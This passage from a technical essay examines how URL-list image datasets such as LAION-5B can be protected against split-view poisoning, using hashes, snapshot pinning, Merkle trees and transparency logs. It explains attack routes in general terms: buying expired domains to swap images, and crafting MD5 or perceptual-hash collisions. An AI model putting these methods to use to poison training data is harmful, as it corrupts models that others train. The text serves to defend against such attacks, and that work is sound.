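There appears to be no similar survey of lists released in 2025 and 2026. Hashes carry over when people build new lists from old ones. Hennara's upload, for example, has new captions for images from DataComp-1B, a selection of 1.4 billion pairs from CommonPool, but it keeps the SHA-256 column, so later users can check the images against CommonPool's hashes.

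The hashes in Re-LAION-5B today are probably MD5, though this is harder to establish. LAION refers to MD5 image hashes when it explains how clients can protect themselves, and the example on PyPI for checking LAION-5B sets both of img2dataset's options to MD5. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, a news report on the release, describes the database as holding a hash of each image file but does not name the hash function.

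LAION's Hugging Face page for the main English part has no dataset card, the document that normally explains a dataset's columns, and only users who share their contact details can open the files. A client therefore has to register to find out whether the list contains hashes and of what type. People are still downloading the list. Two copies of the page, saved at different times, show 1,781 and 4,269 downloads over the previous month.

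The SHA-256 hashes that Carlini and colleagues mention may have been in the original files, which LAION withdrew in December 2023 after researchers found links to illegal images in them. The old address of LAION-2B-en now leads to LAION's revised list. A client running an old download script could therefore get a changed list as well as changed images.

Official guidance now recommends the same procedure but does not require it. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as a basic integrity check for web downloads, in which the provider publishes cryptographic hashes and the downloader verifies the data against them. In *AI Data Security* (May 2025), the NSA, CISA and their partners advise maintainers to attach a hash to the raw data their lists refer to, and advise clients to check the hash when they download and discard whatever fails.

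### LAION's hashes are newer than its list

A hash protects an image only against changes made after the hash is computed. LAION computed its hashes in March 2023, when the list was at least several months old, but its accounts of the list's exact age conflict. According to the original datasheet, LAION filtered the images between September 2021 and January 2022, 14 to 18 months before it computed the hashes, and released the dataset in March 2022. According to LAION's 2024 announcement, the dataset draws on crawls up to September 2022, which would make the gap about six months.

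The delay is harmless if LAION hashed the copies it had originally filtered. But if it downloaded the images again in March 2023, an attacker who had bought the sailing club's domain in 2022 could have replaced the lighthouse photo, and LAION would have recorded the poisoned picture's hash as the correct one.

LAION doesn't specify whether it hashed stored files or downloaded the images again. It says it hashed "all the original LAION-5B images", which suggests stored files, since a new download would have missed every image that had disappeared. But the datasheet describes the images as too large to archive, which suggests a new download. LAION could also have kept hashes from an earlier download without keeping the images, but that fits poorly with its statement that it computed them in March 2023.

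The hash column could help show whether LAION hashed earlier copies of the images or downloaded them again. Carlini and colleagues owned six domains for each part of LAION-5B, and for twelve months from August 2022 their server returned an error to every request for an image. Anyone who downloaded the dataset in March 2023 would have received no images from those domains. If the column contains hashes for those images, the hashes must come from earlier copies. If those entries are missing or blank, LAION probably downloaded the images again.

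In the meantime, an attacker had many opportunities. In the 2022 measurements, the share of images on expired domains was 0.29% in LAION-2B-en, 0.55% in LAION-2B-multi and 0.37% in LAION-1B-nolang. This was about 24 million images in all, although not all of their domains were for sale. The search for earlier attacks covered LAION-400M and CC-3M but not LAION-5B, so there is no direct evidence of whether these images were tampered with.

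The case of LAION-400M is clearer and worse. Nobody had saved its original files, so the SHA-256 hashes added in 2023 were almost certainly computed from a later download. In August 2022, Carlini and colleagues counted 183 million changed images, 45% of the list. Most of these differences are probably harmless. The count was already 175 million in April, so many may come from differences in how the two groups processed the images. But where an image really had changed, a later hash would validate a version that LAION's filters had never checked.

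A maintainer who has to download the images again can reduce this risk by checking each file before recording its hash. *LAION-5B* gives the dimensions and a caption-match score for every picture, and the maintainer could leave out any image whose values no longer agree. This would catch most careless substitutions, including the advertisement that a domain squatter returns for every request. It would be weaker against an attacker who had read the list, because matching the dimensions is easy and an attacker can alter a picture to obtain a particular score.

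Publishing the date of each hash would also help, since the client would know when the protection began. A second set of hashes from another organisation would help too. Carlini and colleagues put their own hashes in public storage for the datasets they had original or "near-original" copies of. If two hashes of an image from different dates match, the image was the same on both dates, and an attacker would have had to replace it before the earlier date.

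CommonPool avoids the problem of separate downloads. Gadre and colleagues had to download the images before filtering them, and could therefore hash the same files that their filters had examined. They tried to download about 40 billion images, obtained 16.8 billion, and removed unsafe images and near-copies of test images before choosing the final 12.8 billion.

CommonPool's addresses and captions come from Common Crawl snapshots made between 2014 and 2022. Gadre and colleagues could have downloaded the picture for a 2014 caption years later, after the domain had changed hands. The hashes don't protect against a picture being replaced before the download. The filters give some protection, but they check only for unsafe material and test images, so a harmless-looking photograph of the wrong subject would pass.

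### MD5 or SHA-256

Child-protection organisations share MD5 hashes of known illegal images. Because LAION also used MD5, in 2024 it could match its own hashes against theirs without opening any of the pictures. MD5 is also adequate against accidental collisions, since the chance that any two different images among 5.5 billion share a hash is less than one in 10^19.

MD5's strength against a deliberate attack depends on who supplied the original file. An attacker who buys the sailing club's domain must find a second preimage, a different file with the same hash as the original, and MD5 still resists this in practice. NIST's rule for SHA-256 would give MD5 about 117 bits of strength for a file the size of the lighthouse photograph, so a machine that tried a billion billion files per second would need around five billion years. In 2009, Sasaki and Aoki published a preimage attack on MD5, but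 it takes even more steps, about 2^123.

*Trainwreck* (2023), a paper about sabotaging image classifiers through their training data, describes MD5 as much weaker than this. It warns that an attacker may easily be able to add data to the beginning or end of a poisoned file until its hash matches the original's. That would be a practical second-preimage attack, which no cryptographer has published. The paper's recommendation to use SHA-256 or SHA-512 instead is good, but the stronger argument for it is that MD5 no longer resists collisions.

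Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced the first MD5 collisions in 2004, and an ordinary computer can now produce one quickly. In 2012, investigators discovered that attackers had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft certificate for the Flame espionage malware.

MD5 is risky for a URL list because someone who controls an image before the maintainer hashes it could prepare a harmless and a poisoned file with the same MD5 hash. They could then replace the harmless file with the poisoned one after the maintainer records the hash. The swap would fail with SHA-256, because nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. LAION's SHA-1 hashes are not a good substitute, because researchers have produced SHA-1 collisions since 2017 and img2dataset does not offer SHA-1.

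An attacker would have to know in advance that the maintainer would use MD5. Few people could have expected this of LAION-5B, which had no image hashes until 2023. The delay before LAION computed them is probably the more serious weakness. If LAION did download the images again that March, anyone who controlled a listed URL at the time could have served a poisoned image without needing a collision, because the filtering was already over.

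Future lists are more exposed to collisions because attackers can now read in public documentation that at least one large dataset relies on MD5. A maintainer who wants MD5 hashes to compare images with the child-protection records can publish SHA-256 hashes as well, and clients can use those for the security check. The two hashes take up 48 bytes per image, or about 265 gigabytes for all of Re-LAION-5B.

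## The data lost to exact matching, and why perceptual hashes do not replace it

Hashes take up little storage, but a client that checks them loses images. The check rejects every file whose bytes have changed, and websites change their image files for many ordinary reasons.

### How much of Conceptual Captions 3M still matched

Carlini and colleagues could measure this loss for CC-3M because they had the files from its first download in 2018. In 2023 they downloaded from the same addresses again and compared the hashes. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, and only 1.1 million had the same hash.

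The client loses pictures to link rot, when an address no longer returns anything, and to content drift, when an address returns something different from before. The change may be harmless or malicious.

| What the address returned in 2023 | Images | Share of the original 3.3 million | Share of the 2.9 million still online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (link rot) | 0.4 million | 12% | – |
| A different file (content drift) | 1.8 million | 55% | 62% |
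| The original file | 1.1 million | 33% | 38% |

Link rot affects every client, whether or not they check hashes. Checking hashes also discards the 1.8 million drifted images. In 2023, it would have cut a client's training set from 2.9 million images to 1.1 million.

The loss grows with the time between capture and download. At a steady rate, CC-3M would have lost about 20% of its remaining pictures each year. The actual loss was probably less even, since a website can change all of its files in a single day.

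Almost everything the check rejects is harmless, so a failed check is very weak evidence of an attack. If an attacker had bought control of 0.01% of CC-3M, which is 330 pictures, the check would remove all of them, along with more than 5,000 harmless pictures for every poisoned one.

The counts of changed images in LAION-400M measure drift less precisely because they come from CLIP embeddings instead of hashes. Carlini and colleagues counted an image as changed if the cosine similarity between its old and new embeddings was below 0.99, which gave 175 million changed images by April 2022 and 183 million by August.

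These totals probably overstate the drift, because the two groups may have processed the pictures differently. If 35 million pictures a month had changed between the release in November 2021 and April, another 140 million should have changed by August, but the count rose by only 8 million. The later rise, about 6% of the list per year, may be a better guide to how often the visible content changes. This rate should be lower than the yearly loss for CC-3M, because recompressing a picture changes its hash but usually changes its embedding very little.

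### Why harmless files change

Carlini and colleagues list re-encoding, cropping, resizing and uploading a higher-resolution version as harmless changes that alter an image's hash. Suppose the sailing club with the lighthouse photograph moves its website to a new hosting company, whose software saves the photograph again at lower quality. The software may also shrink the photograph to fit a new layout or crop it for a gallery. A year later, a member replaces it with the camera's original file. The hash check fails after each of these changes, even though the address still shows the same lighthouse.

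Deleting the date and camera model stored in an image file changes its hash without changing any pixels. Some servers also choose an image format to suit the program requesting it, so a browser and a download tool can receive different files from the same address.

A maintainer could hash the decoded pixels instead of the file, so that deleting camera data would not change the hash. Recompression still would, because it alters the pixels slightly, and the hash could also differ between computers. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, decoded the same video files on two computers with different types of processor. The raw frames were identical, but the same version of a software library converted them to different RGB values, so hashes of those values would not have matched even though the files were unchanged.

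### The dispute over whether hashing solves the problem

When reviewers of the poisoning study called hashing a standard protection, Carlini and colleagues replied that checking hashes cuts CC-3M to a third of its size. They also wrote that the maintainers of LAION-400M made the hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

The reviewers have a point, because package managers, the programs that install software from public collections, commonly check a hash before they install anything. But that check almost never rejects a genuine file, because a software publisher intends each release to stay the same. The sailing club has not promised to keep its photographs unchanged, and most pictures on the web are not meant to stay fixed either.

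Carlini and colleagues understate the problem when they compare it to SQL injection. A programmer can completely defend against SQL injection with a little effort and without turning away legitimate users, whereas a complete defence against split-view poisoning would have required a CC-3M client to discard 62% of the available pictures.

Their claim about accuracy has less support. They did not train one model on all the reachable pictures and another on only the matching ones, so they did not measure how much the check reduces accuracy. Dataset builders often discard a larger share than this. LAION-5B and DataComp-1B each contain only about a tenth of the material their builders started from. However, those builders were selecting for quality, while a hash check favors websites that do not change their files. Such sites are probably older and less active, so the surviving pictures may be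 less representative as well as fewer.

The reviewers also wanted more discussion of how to tell trustworthy edits from untrustworthy ones. Content drift raises this problem because the client must accept the club's recompressed photograph and reject an attacker's replacement.

### How a perceptual hash works

Perceptual hashes seem to offer such a check, because a small change to a picture changes few or none of the hash's bits. The ones published with COYO-700M use a method called pHash. A typical version has four steps:

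1. Shrink the picture to 32 by 32 greyscale pixels.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture. Each pattern has a coefficient, a number that gives its strength.
3. Keep the 64 coefficients that belong to the broadest patterns.
4. Find the median of these coefficients. Write 1 for each coefficient above the median and 0 for each of the others.

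The resulting hash is 64 bits long, a quarter of the length of a SHA-256 value. To compare two pictures, a program counts the positions at which their hashes differ and accepts the pair if there are few enough differences. Here is a miniature version with eight coefficients:

| Picture | Coefficients | Median | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40, −12, 7, 3, −5, 9, −20, 1 | 2 | 10110100 |
| Recompressed | 39, −12, 8, 1, −5, 9, −19, 2 | 1.5 | 10100101 |

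Recompression changed five coefficients slightly, but only the two nearest the median crossed it. The hashes therefore differ in two bits, and a program that allows two differing bits would accept the image.

Compression mainly removes fine texture, which pHash doesn't use, and resizing preserves the broad pattern of light and dark. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 21 image fingerprints, including pHash, by searching for altered pictures in a collection of nearly 99,000. All of them performed almost perfectly on compression, rescaling and changes of brightness or colour.

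Cropped pictures were much harder to match. When the researchers kept only the central 70% of each side, a search with PDQ, Meta's perceptual hash, never ranked the right original first. Newer fingerprints based on neural networks did much better, with DINOv2-S finding 91% of the cropped pictures and SSCD finding 98%. A simple perceptual hash would therefore keep most of CC-3M's recompressed and resized pictures but lose many of the cropped ones. Carlini and colleagues don't report how many of the 1.8 million changes were of each kind.

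### Why an attacker can match a perceptual hash

An attacker trying to match a target SHA-256 value can't tell whether a change to the picture helped, because a near miss looks like any other wrong value. With a perceptual hash, a small change to the picture has a small effect on the coefficients, so the attacker can keep the changes that bring the hash closer to the target and undo the rest.

Suppose COYO-700M lists the lighthouse photograph. The attacker can read its pHash in the published list, then take the picture they want the model to learn and slightly adjust its broad areas of light and dark until enough of the 64 bits match. The fine detail can stay, since it doesn't affect the hash. The allowance for harmless changes makes this easier. If the client accepts up to ten differing bits, about 184 billion different 64-bit values count as a match.

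Security researchers call this a targeted collision, the counterpart of a second preimage for a cryptographic hash. A poisoner needs this kind of attack. Researchers distinguish it from evasion, in which someone alters a known picture until it no longer matches its original hash, for instance to re-upload a banned picture.

Kazempourradi and colleagues cite earlier attacks that produced both collisions and evasions. Researchers did this to NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash, with changes too small to see. Others evaded PDQ and Microsoft's PhotoDNA and forged targeted collisions without using the hashes' internal workings.

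Carlini and colleagues therefore concluded that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent split-view poisoning, and they left testing near-duplicate checks to future research. Perceptual hashes would still stop a careless attacker. In the LAION-400M experiment, for example, the researchers replaced 1,000 different pictures with unmodified copies of one photograph, and a pHash comparison would have rejected nearly all of them.

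### Attempts to strengthen perceptual hashes

Some designers train a hash on deliberately altered pictures so that it learns to resist them, a method called adversarial training. According to *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025), this alone makes both collisions and evasion extremely difficult, even for an attacker who has the model's weights. Later tests contradict the claim about evasion. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked eight perceptual hashes based on neural networks, with full knowledge of how each one worked. On average, 98.6% of the attacks succeeded, including all of those against DINOHash, whose designers had used adversarial training.

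Sun and colleagues then added a defence called DualShield and let the attacker adapt to it. DualShield compares the two pictures many times, adding fresh random noise to both each time, and accepts the majority result. This reduced the attacker's average success rate to 43.8%. DualShield also alters each reference picture slightly before its owner publishes it, so that later copies are harder to push past the matching threshold. With both measures, the attacker's success rate fell to 11.8%.

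These are good results against an adaptive attacker, but DualShield is poorly suited to a URL-list dataset. A maintainer such as LAION can't alter photographs before other people publish them. The repeated comparison also requires the reference picture, and a client who already had it would have no reason to download it again.

Sun and colleagues tested evasion attacks and left collision attacks to later work. Resistance to evasion does not show that a hash resists collisions, because a hash can resist evasion simply by matching too many pictures. With DualShield, no attack evaded C-PDQ, one of the eight hashes, but C-PDQ also matched 100% of unrelated pairs.

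*Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) studies a more formal, cryptographic approach, a hash that shows whether two images are within a set distance of each other, where distance is the sum of the differences between their pixels. The hash takes the form of a polynomial. Another polynomial that collides with it is trivial to find, but an attacker can use the collision only if that polynomial belongs to a real image. Even a secure version would have limited use here, because a pixel-by-pixel distance can't be used to match a cropped picture to the original.

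Publishing perceptual hashes may also harm privacy. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct recognisable images from PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash values. A detailed perceptual hash in a URL-list dataset could therefore reveal part of a private photograph even after the website removes it. The risk is probably smaller for COYO-700M, because its 64-bit pHashes hold less information than PDQ's 256-bit hashes.

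Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft similarly concluded in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) that fingerprinting is not a viable way to validate media with high confidence, though it can help investigators who examine files by hand.

Perceptual hashes are more useful when nobody is manipulating images to defeat them. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, used them to find at least 118,000 duplicate pairs among 565,000 three-dimensional medical images from 1,034 public datasets, but warned that hashing alone cannot detect every duplicate.

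### What researchers check when they rebuild a dataset

Researchers who rebuild a dataset from its addresses may use neither kind of hash. Incidents1M, a collection of more than a million pictures of disasters and accidents, was published as a file of labels and web addresses. In *Theia*, Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026) downloaded 100,000 of the pictures to add captions. Their program saved each download under a temporary name and renamed it only after confirming that the file was complete. This kept out partial downloads and error pages returned as image files. When an address still failed after several attempts, the program replaced it with another from the remaining 1.7 million.

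These checks establish that each file is an intact image, but not that it is the image the original annotators labelled. Giano and colleagues describe no comparison with the original files. The program would reject dead addresses, which can't poison the dataset, but it would keep a complete, valid JPEG served by an attacker who had bought a lapsed domain.

Two AI models then wrote captions for the downloaded pictures, and a third checked the captions against the original labels without seeing the pictures. The smaller captioning model mentioned only 46.0% of the incidents the annotators had recorded. Giano and colleagues attribute the disagreements to cautious captions and annotator mistakes, and show examples of the mistakes. Content drift could also cause disagreements. If a website had replaced a photograph of a flood with its logo, an accurate caption would not mention a flood, and the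 evaluation would count this as an omission. A hash of each picture from the time of labelling would have helped distinguish drift from the other causes.

Writing new captions weakens one form of the attack. An attacker who pairs an unrelated photograph with the caption "apple" relies on the client keeping that caption, so an accurate new one would remove the false pairing. Anyone who trains on the original captions would still be exposed.

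A maintainer can avoid drift by hosting the pictures. Clients of a URL-list dataset could reduce their losses by combining the hash check with the ownership test that Carlini and colleagues used to search for earlier attacks. The client would keep every exact match, and would also keep a changed picture if its domain had not changed hands since the capture time. This would save the sailing club's recompressed photograph and reject a picture from someone who had bought the club's lapsed domain. This method is more selective than img2dataset's optional check, which drops every mismatch, but nobody appears to have tested it on a whole dataset. It would also miss an attacker who broke into the club's website and replaced the photograph while the club still owned the domain.

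## Pinning a dataset to a fixed copy

Clients have to tell harmless changes from attacks only because they download files from the original websites. A maintainer can instead store every file once and have all clients train on the stored copy. If a website later recompresses an image or loses its domain to an attacker, no client's training set changes. For CC-3M, a copy made in 2018 would have kept the two thirds of the pictures that hash-checking clients had lost to link rot and content drift by 2023.

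Carlini and colleagues cite YFCC100M as an example of a dataset distributed as a fixed copy. It contains about 100 million Flickr photographs and videos that their owners had released under Creative Commons licences. Its maintainers therefore had permission to distribute copies, whereas LAION lacks that permission for most of its pictures.

Size alone doesn't rule out a fixed copy of a larger dataset. Common Crawl's archive for July 2026 holds 2.14 billion web pages, with 364 tebibytes (about 400 terabytes) of uncompressed content, compared with 240 terabytes for a full download of LAION-5B. The stored files are smaller because web pages compress much better than photographs, but Common Crawl is a non-profit and still publishes a new archive most months. Copyright and privacy are harder problems, because a maintainer who hosts the content has to answer requests to remove it.

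### Names that move and names that don't

Snapshot pinning means naming one fixed copy of a dataset by a hash or revision identifier and training only on that copy. A label such as "latest" doesn't pin the dataset, because whoever runs the repository can later attach the label to different files.

Hugging Face stores each dataset as a repository in Git, a version-control system. Git records each state of the files as a commit and identifies it by a hash that depends on the files, their names and the earlier commits. Branch and tag names also refer to commits, but they don't depend on the content. A branch, such as "main", moves to the newest commit whenever someone with permission adds one. A tag usually marks a release and is supposed to stay on the same commit, but the repository's owner can delete it and recreate it on another.

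Clients choose a dataset version with the `revision` option. Hugging Face's *Load*, a guide to its datasets library, explains that the option accepts a tag, a branch or a commit hash. The guide's example uses the branch "main", so a client who copies it gets whatever that branch contains that day. The default is also "main", according to BOINC AI's *Loading methods*, a copy of an older reference manual for the library. In the library's introduction, Hugging Face asks users to pin the revision so that others can reproduce their work.

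A date in a name doesn't guarantee a fixed copy either. The guide loads one Wikipedia dataset from a folder labelled 20231101, but it uses the "main" branch, where the maintainer could replace the files and keep the label.

Pinning also fixes only what the repository contains. Re-LAION-5B's repository contains addresses and captions, so a client who pins its commit hash gets the same list every time but still has to fetch the pictures from the live web and needs the image hashes to check them. The guide also mentions laion-1m, whose entries contain the image bytes, so its commit hash fixes the pictures too.

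### Manifests and Merkle trees

A manifest lists a dataset's items with their hashes. A maintainer can hash the manifest itself to get a single value that identifies the whole dataset, because a change to any item changes its hash and therefore the manifest. But a client needs the entire manifest to check one picture against that value, and for Re-LAION-5B with SHA-256 the manifest holds 177 gigabytes of hashes.

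A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose a dataset has four files, A, B, C and D, where C is the lighthouse photograph, and H(x, y) is the hash of x followed by y.

1. The maintainer hashes each file, which gives a, b, c and d.
2. The maintainer hashes these values in pairs: p = H(a, b) and q = H(c, d).
3. The maintainer hashes the two results together and publishes the root, r = H(p, q).

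To prove that the lighthouse photograph belongs to the dataset, the maintainer sends it to the client with two hashes, d and p. The client hashes the photograph to get c, computes H(c, d) and then H(p, H(c, d)), and compares the result with r. The client does not need A, B or D. If an attacker swaps the photograph, the result will not equal r unless the attacker can find a different input with the same hash at one of the steps.

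Doubling the number of files adds one hash to the proof. Re-LAION-5B has about 5.5 billion items, which is between 2^32 and 2^33, so proving that one picture belongs to it takes 33 hashes, or 1,056 bytes with SHA-256. The tree also helps two people whose roots differ find a changed file. They compare the hashes of the tree's two halves, then do the same within whichever half differs, and reach a changed file after 33 rounds.

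Without a precaution, someone could present the 64 bytes of a and b as a file in the dataset, and the proof would succeed. Certificate transparency's public logs prevent this by putting one marker byte in front of each item before hashing it and a different one in front of each pair.

A client that downloads a whole dataset gains little from the tree, since it has to hash every file anyway. The tree is more useful to someone who trains on a subset, such as LAION-Aesthetics, and wants to check that each image came from the full dataset.

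### What four systems fix in practice

Git commits work much like a Merkle tree, because the hash of a folder covers the hashes of the files inside it. Hugging Face stores large files outside Git and puts a small pointer with each file's SHA-256 hash in the repository, so the commit hash covers those files too. However, this protects users only if their software recomputes the hashes. By default, the datasets library skips the checksums of downloaded files, so a user who requests a particular commit is trusting Hugging Face to send the right data.

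Common Crawl stores pages in WARC files, a web archive format. Each page's record includes a payload digest, normally a SHA-1 hash of the stored content, which the public index repeats. The digest helps find duplicates and damaged records, but it is weak evidence against tampering because it is stored beside the page. It may also differ from the hash of the original file because Common Crawl cuts off very long content. The limit was 1 mebibyte until March 2025 and has been 5 mebibytes since then, according to an erratum (Common Crawl, 2025).

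The Stack v2 is a large collection of source code that the BigCode project released in 2024 for training programming models. Like LAION-5B, it is distributed as a list, and clients download the files themselves. The files come from Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, so an attacker has no domain to buy. The list identifies each file by a value that Software Heritage computes from the file's content, so anyone who receives a file can check it by recomputing the identifier. The example script on the dataset's page omits this check. The identifiers use SHA-1, which no longer resists collisions, although Software Heritage also records SHA-256 values.

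Croissant, a metadata format from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives publishers a standard way to describe a dataset, with a field for the SHA-256 hash of each file. It doesn't host the data itself. The field is useful only if the publisher enters the correct hash. In descriptions that Hugging Face generated automatically in 2024, the field for the repository held a link to Croissant's bug tracker instead of a hash.

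| System | What the identifier fixes | Who can change or withdraw the data | Do clients check it by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | All the files in one commit | The repository's owner can move names or delete the repository, and the site can remove it | The datasets library does not compare file checksums |
| Common Crawl | The stored content of each page | Common Crawl | warcio, a common Python reader, checks digests only on request |
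| The Stack v2 | Each source file | BigCode controls the list, and Software Heritage controls the files | Not in the example script |
| Croissant | Each file with a valid hash | Whoever publishes the description or hosts the files | It depends on the program that reads the description |

A client can add the missing check to any of these systems. A simpler precaution is to download the data once, hash it, and keep a private copy to use in every later training run. This protects the client from later changes by the host, but it doesn't show that the first download matched everyone else's.

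### How LAION removed entries from LAION-5B

Fixed datasets preserve illegal and private material along with everything else. The best-known removal concerned LAION-5B's list of addresses.

On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links in LAION-5B to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse images. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* reports more than 3,000 suspected images, about a third of which outside organisations had validated. LAION withdrew the dataset the same day. LAION (2023) called the withdrawal temporary and added, after a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, required such data to be deleted immediately. LAION later complained that it had heard about the report from Bloomberg a day before publication, and that the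 researchers should have warned it first.

LAION then had to find the illegal entries among 5.8 billion without opening the pictures. The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied 16.2 million hashes of known images and links, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION compared them with the hashes it had computed in March 2023 as a defence against poisoning, and removed 2,236 links. The three sources produced 18, 1,129 and 1,714 matches. The total of 2,861 is more than the number of links removed, so some images were presumably on more than one list. LAION estimates that 1,228 of the removed links were already dead.

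LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to abuse images its partners knew about. The dataset could have contained more, because the partners did not know of every such image and exact hashes miss any copy that a website had resized or recompressed.

LAION published the result on 30 August 2024 as two new versions. The research version leaves out the matched links and about 65 million other entries that an automatic classifier had rated very likely unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious keywords. The research-safe version also leaves out most sexual or otherwise unsuitable pictures, which brings the total left out to about 176 million entries. LAION also removed up to 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose children's private information.

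People who still had the old list could clean it with a diff, a comparison of two versions that shows which entries are missing from the newer one. They would delete those entries and any pictures downloaded from them. LAION considers the diff safe to share because it hides the illegal links among many others. About one in 29,000 of the 65 million entries missing from the research version was a match. A list of only the 2,236 matching addresses would have shown people where to find abuse images.

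### What removal does to reproducibility

A 2022 paper on a model trained on LAION-5B refers to a list that LAION no longer distributes. Anyone who repeats the experiment today with the research version is missing at least 1.1% of the entries. LAION argues that this does not significantly affect the dataset's value as a research reference. That is plausible for a model's average accuracy, but the missing pictures are mostly of one kind, so a study of how models handle unsafe content could give quite different results.

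The removals LAION describes also don't account for the full drop in entries between versions. LAION's December 2023 notice put the old list at more than 5.85 billion entries, and Re-LAION-5B has 5,526,641,167. The difference is over 320 million, but LAION describes only 176 million removals for the stricter version. There may be a simple explanation, such as entries without usable hashes, but LAION didn't give one in its announcement. Outsiders could check if LAION published a manifest for each version and a count of removals by reason.

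BigCode's terms of use require people who download The Stack v2 to update to the newest usable version after the maintainers act on removal requests. This respects programmers who want their code taken out, but a client can't both follow the terms and stay pinned to an old version. The most the client can do is record exactly which version each model was trained on.

### The dispute over Common Crawl's archives

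Publishers have been asking Common Crawl to delete their articles since at least July 2023, when The New York Times sent it a notice. The Times later counted at least 16 million records from its websites in the archives. In November 2023, a Times spokesperson told a reporter that Common Crawl had complied. But a 2025 investigation by Alex Reisner for The Atlantic, summarised in PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, found that many of the articles were still there and that none of the content files appeared to have changed since 2016.

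Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), replied in *Setting the Record Straight* on the day the article appeared. He denied misleading publishers and described WARC files as "immutable", meaning that Common Crawl can't edit them after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools and indices. He added that an index search that finds no captures of a page does not show what the archive stores.

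Common Crawl's files are "immutable" only by policy, since Common Crawl controls them and could replace them. The News Media Alliance, a publishers' association, points out in its letter *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026) that Common Crawl's terms reserve the right to remove any content at any time. The practical difficulty of removing content is a better safeguard than the policy. The index records where each page begins inside a very large file, so deleting pages can mean rewriting both the file and the index, across many petabytes.

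Common Crawl may also have made exceptions. Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reports that Common Crawl removed two million news articles after a request from BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy organisation. Other removals are possible if Common Crawl rewrote the archive files, but if it only hid the articles from the index, anyone who downloads the files still receives them.

The dispute grew in 2026. In its letter of 29 April, the News Media Alliance wrote that some members had been waiting more than two and a half years for removals, and asked Common Crawl to delete content promptly on request. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that 20 publishers in the group had opted out, including CNN, NBC and USA Today. In June, another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and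 delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports Digital Content Next's allegation that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed a removal and then, after long delays, blamed the cost of technical problems for not carrying it out. Skrenta declined to comment on that letter.

Common Crawl publishes a register of the websites whose owners have sent legal opt-out requests. It introduced the register in September 2025 to alert people who use the archives, and its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes the register as still in development. The News Media Alliance objects that the register contains no instruction to leave out the listed content.

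Hiding pages in the index also weakens the pin. Suppose two clients train on the same monthly crawl. One reads the archive files in full and gets the hidden pages, while the other selects pages through the index and misses them. Both can name the same crawl, but their training sets differ. To describe their data exactly, they would also have to name the version of the index they used or publish a manifest of the pages they kept.

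A Merkle tree lets a maintainer delete content and keep the dataset's identifier. Suppose the maintainer of the four-file dataset has to remove D, and deletes the file but keeps its hash, d. The root stays the same, clients can still verify A, B and C, and everyone can see that one file is missing. A later client can name the original root along with a dated list of deletions. Someone repeating an old experiment still wouldn't have the deleted data. Keeping d also reduces privacy slightly, because anyone who already has a copy of D can hash it and confirm that it was once in the dataset.

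### Who vouches for the manifest

All these checks assume that the client has the right root, which an intruder on the maintainer's server could replace along with the files.

A digital signature lets clients detect this intruder's changes. The maintainer keeps a private key away from the server and uses it to sign a short statement containing the dataset's name, its version, the date and the root. Clients check the signature with the maintainer's public key, which they obtain separately. The intruder can change the files but can't produce a valid signature for the new root.

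A signature doesn't stop a dishonest maintainer, or someone who steals the key, from signing one root for most clients and a different one for a chosen company. Nobody would notice unless the company compared its root with someone else's.

Website certificates have the same weakness. In 2011, attackers who had broken into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued a valid certificate for Google's domains, which someone then used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Certificate transparency makes such certificates much harder to hide, because browsers that enforce it reject a certificate without evidence that public logs have received it. A log for datasets could work in the same way:

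1. The maintainer submits the signed root of each new version to the log.
2. The log's operator adds it to the end of a Merkle tree of all earlier entries and signs the new root of that tree.
3. The client accepts the dataset only with a proof that its root is in the log. With a million entries, the proof takes 20 hashes.
4. The client also asks for proof that the log still contains everything it contained at the client's last visit, so the operator can't quietly drop or alter an entry.
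5. Independent monitors read the log and raise the alarm if two different roots appear for the same version.

The log's operator could still cheat by showing one tree to the chosen company and another to everyone else, which security engineers also call a split view. Clients and monitors therefore have to compare the signed roots they receive from the log, or require signatures from independent witnesses. Even then, the log can't stop a maintainer from poisoning the same version for everybody, and only ensures that the maintainer can't later deny having published it.

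Carlini and colleagues wanted a log entry for every item, which would also help the public find wrong captions and expired domains. They suggested similar records for snapshots and the download software. Item-level logging has a serious disadvantage for a dataset like LAION-5B, because nobody can delete an entry from an append-only log and the 2,236 links would have stayed in it permanently. Logging only the root of each version avoids this and still exposes a maintainer who gives different clients different lists.

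None of the four systems described above includes such a log, and no large web dataset appears to use one. In software, the standard tool for the Go programming language has checked public packages against a public log of their hashes by default since 2019. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool that hashes all of an AI model's files, signs the resulting manifest and can record the signature in a public log. It also works on other collections of files, so a maintainer could use it for a dataset.

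## Frontrunning: why a true copy can still be poisoned

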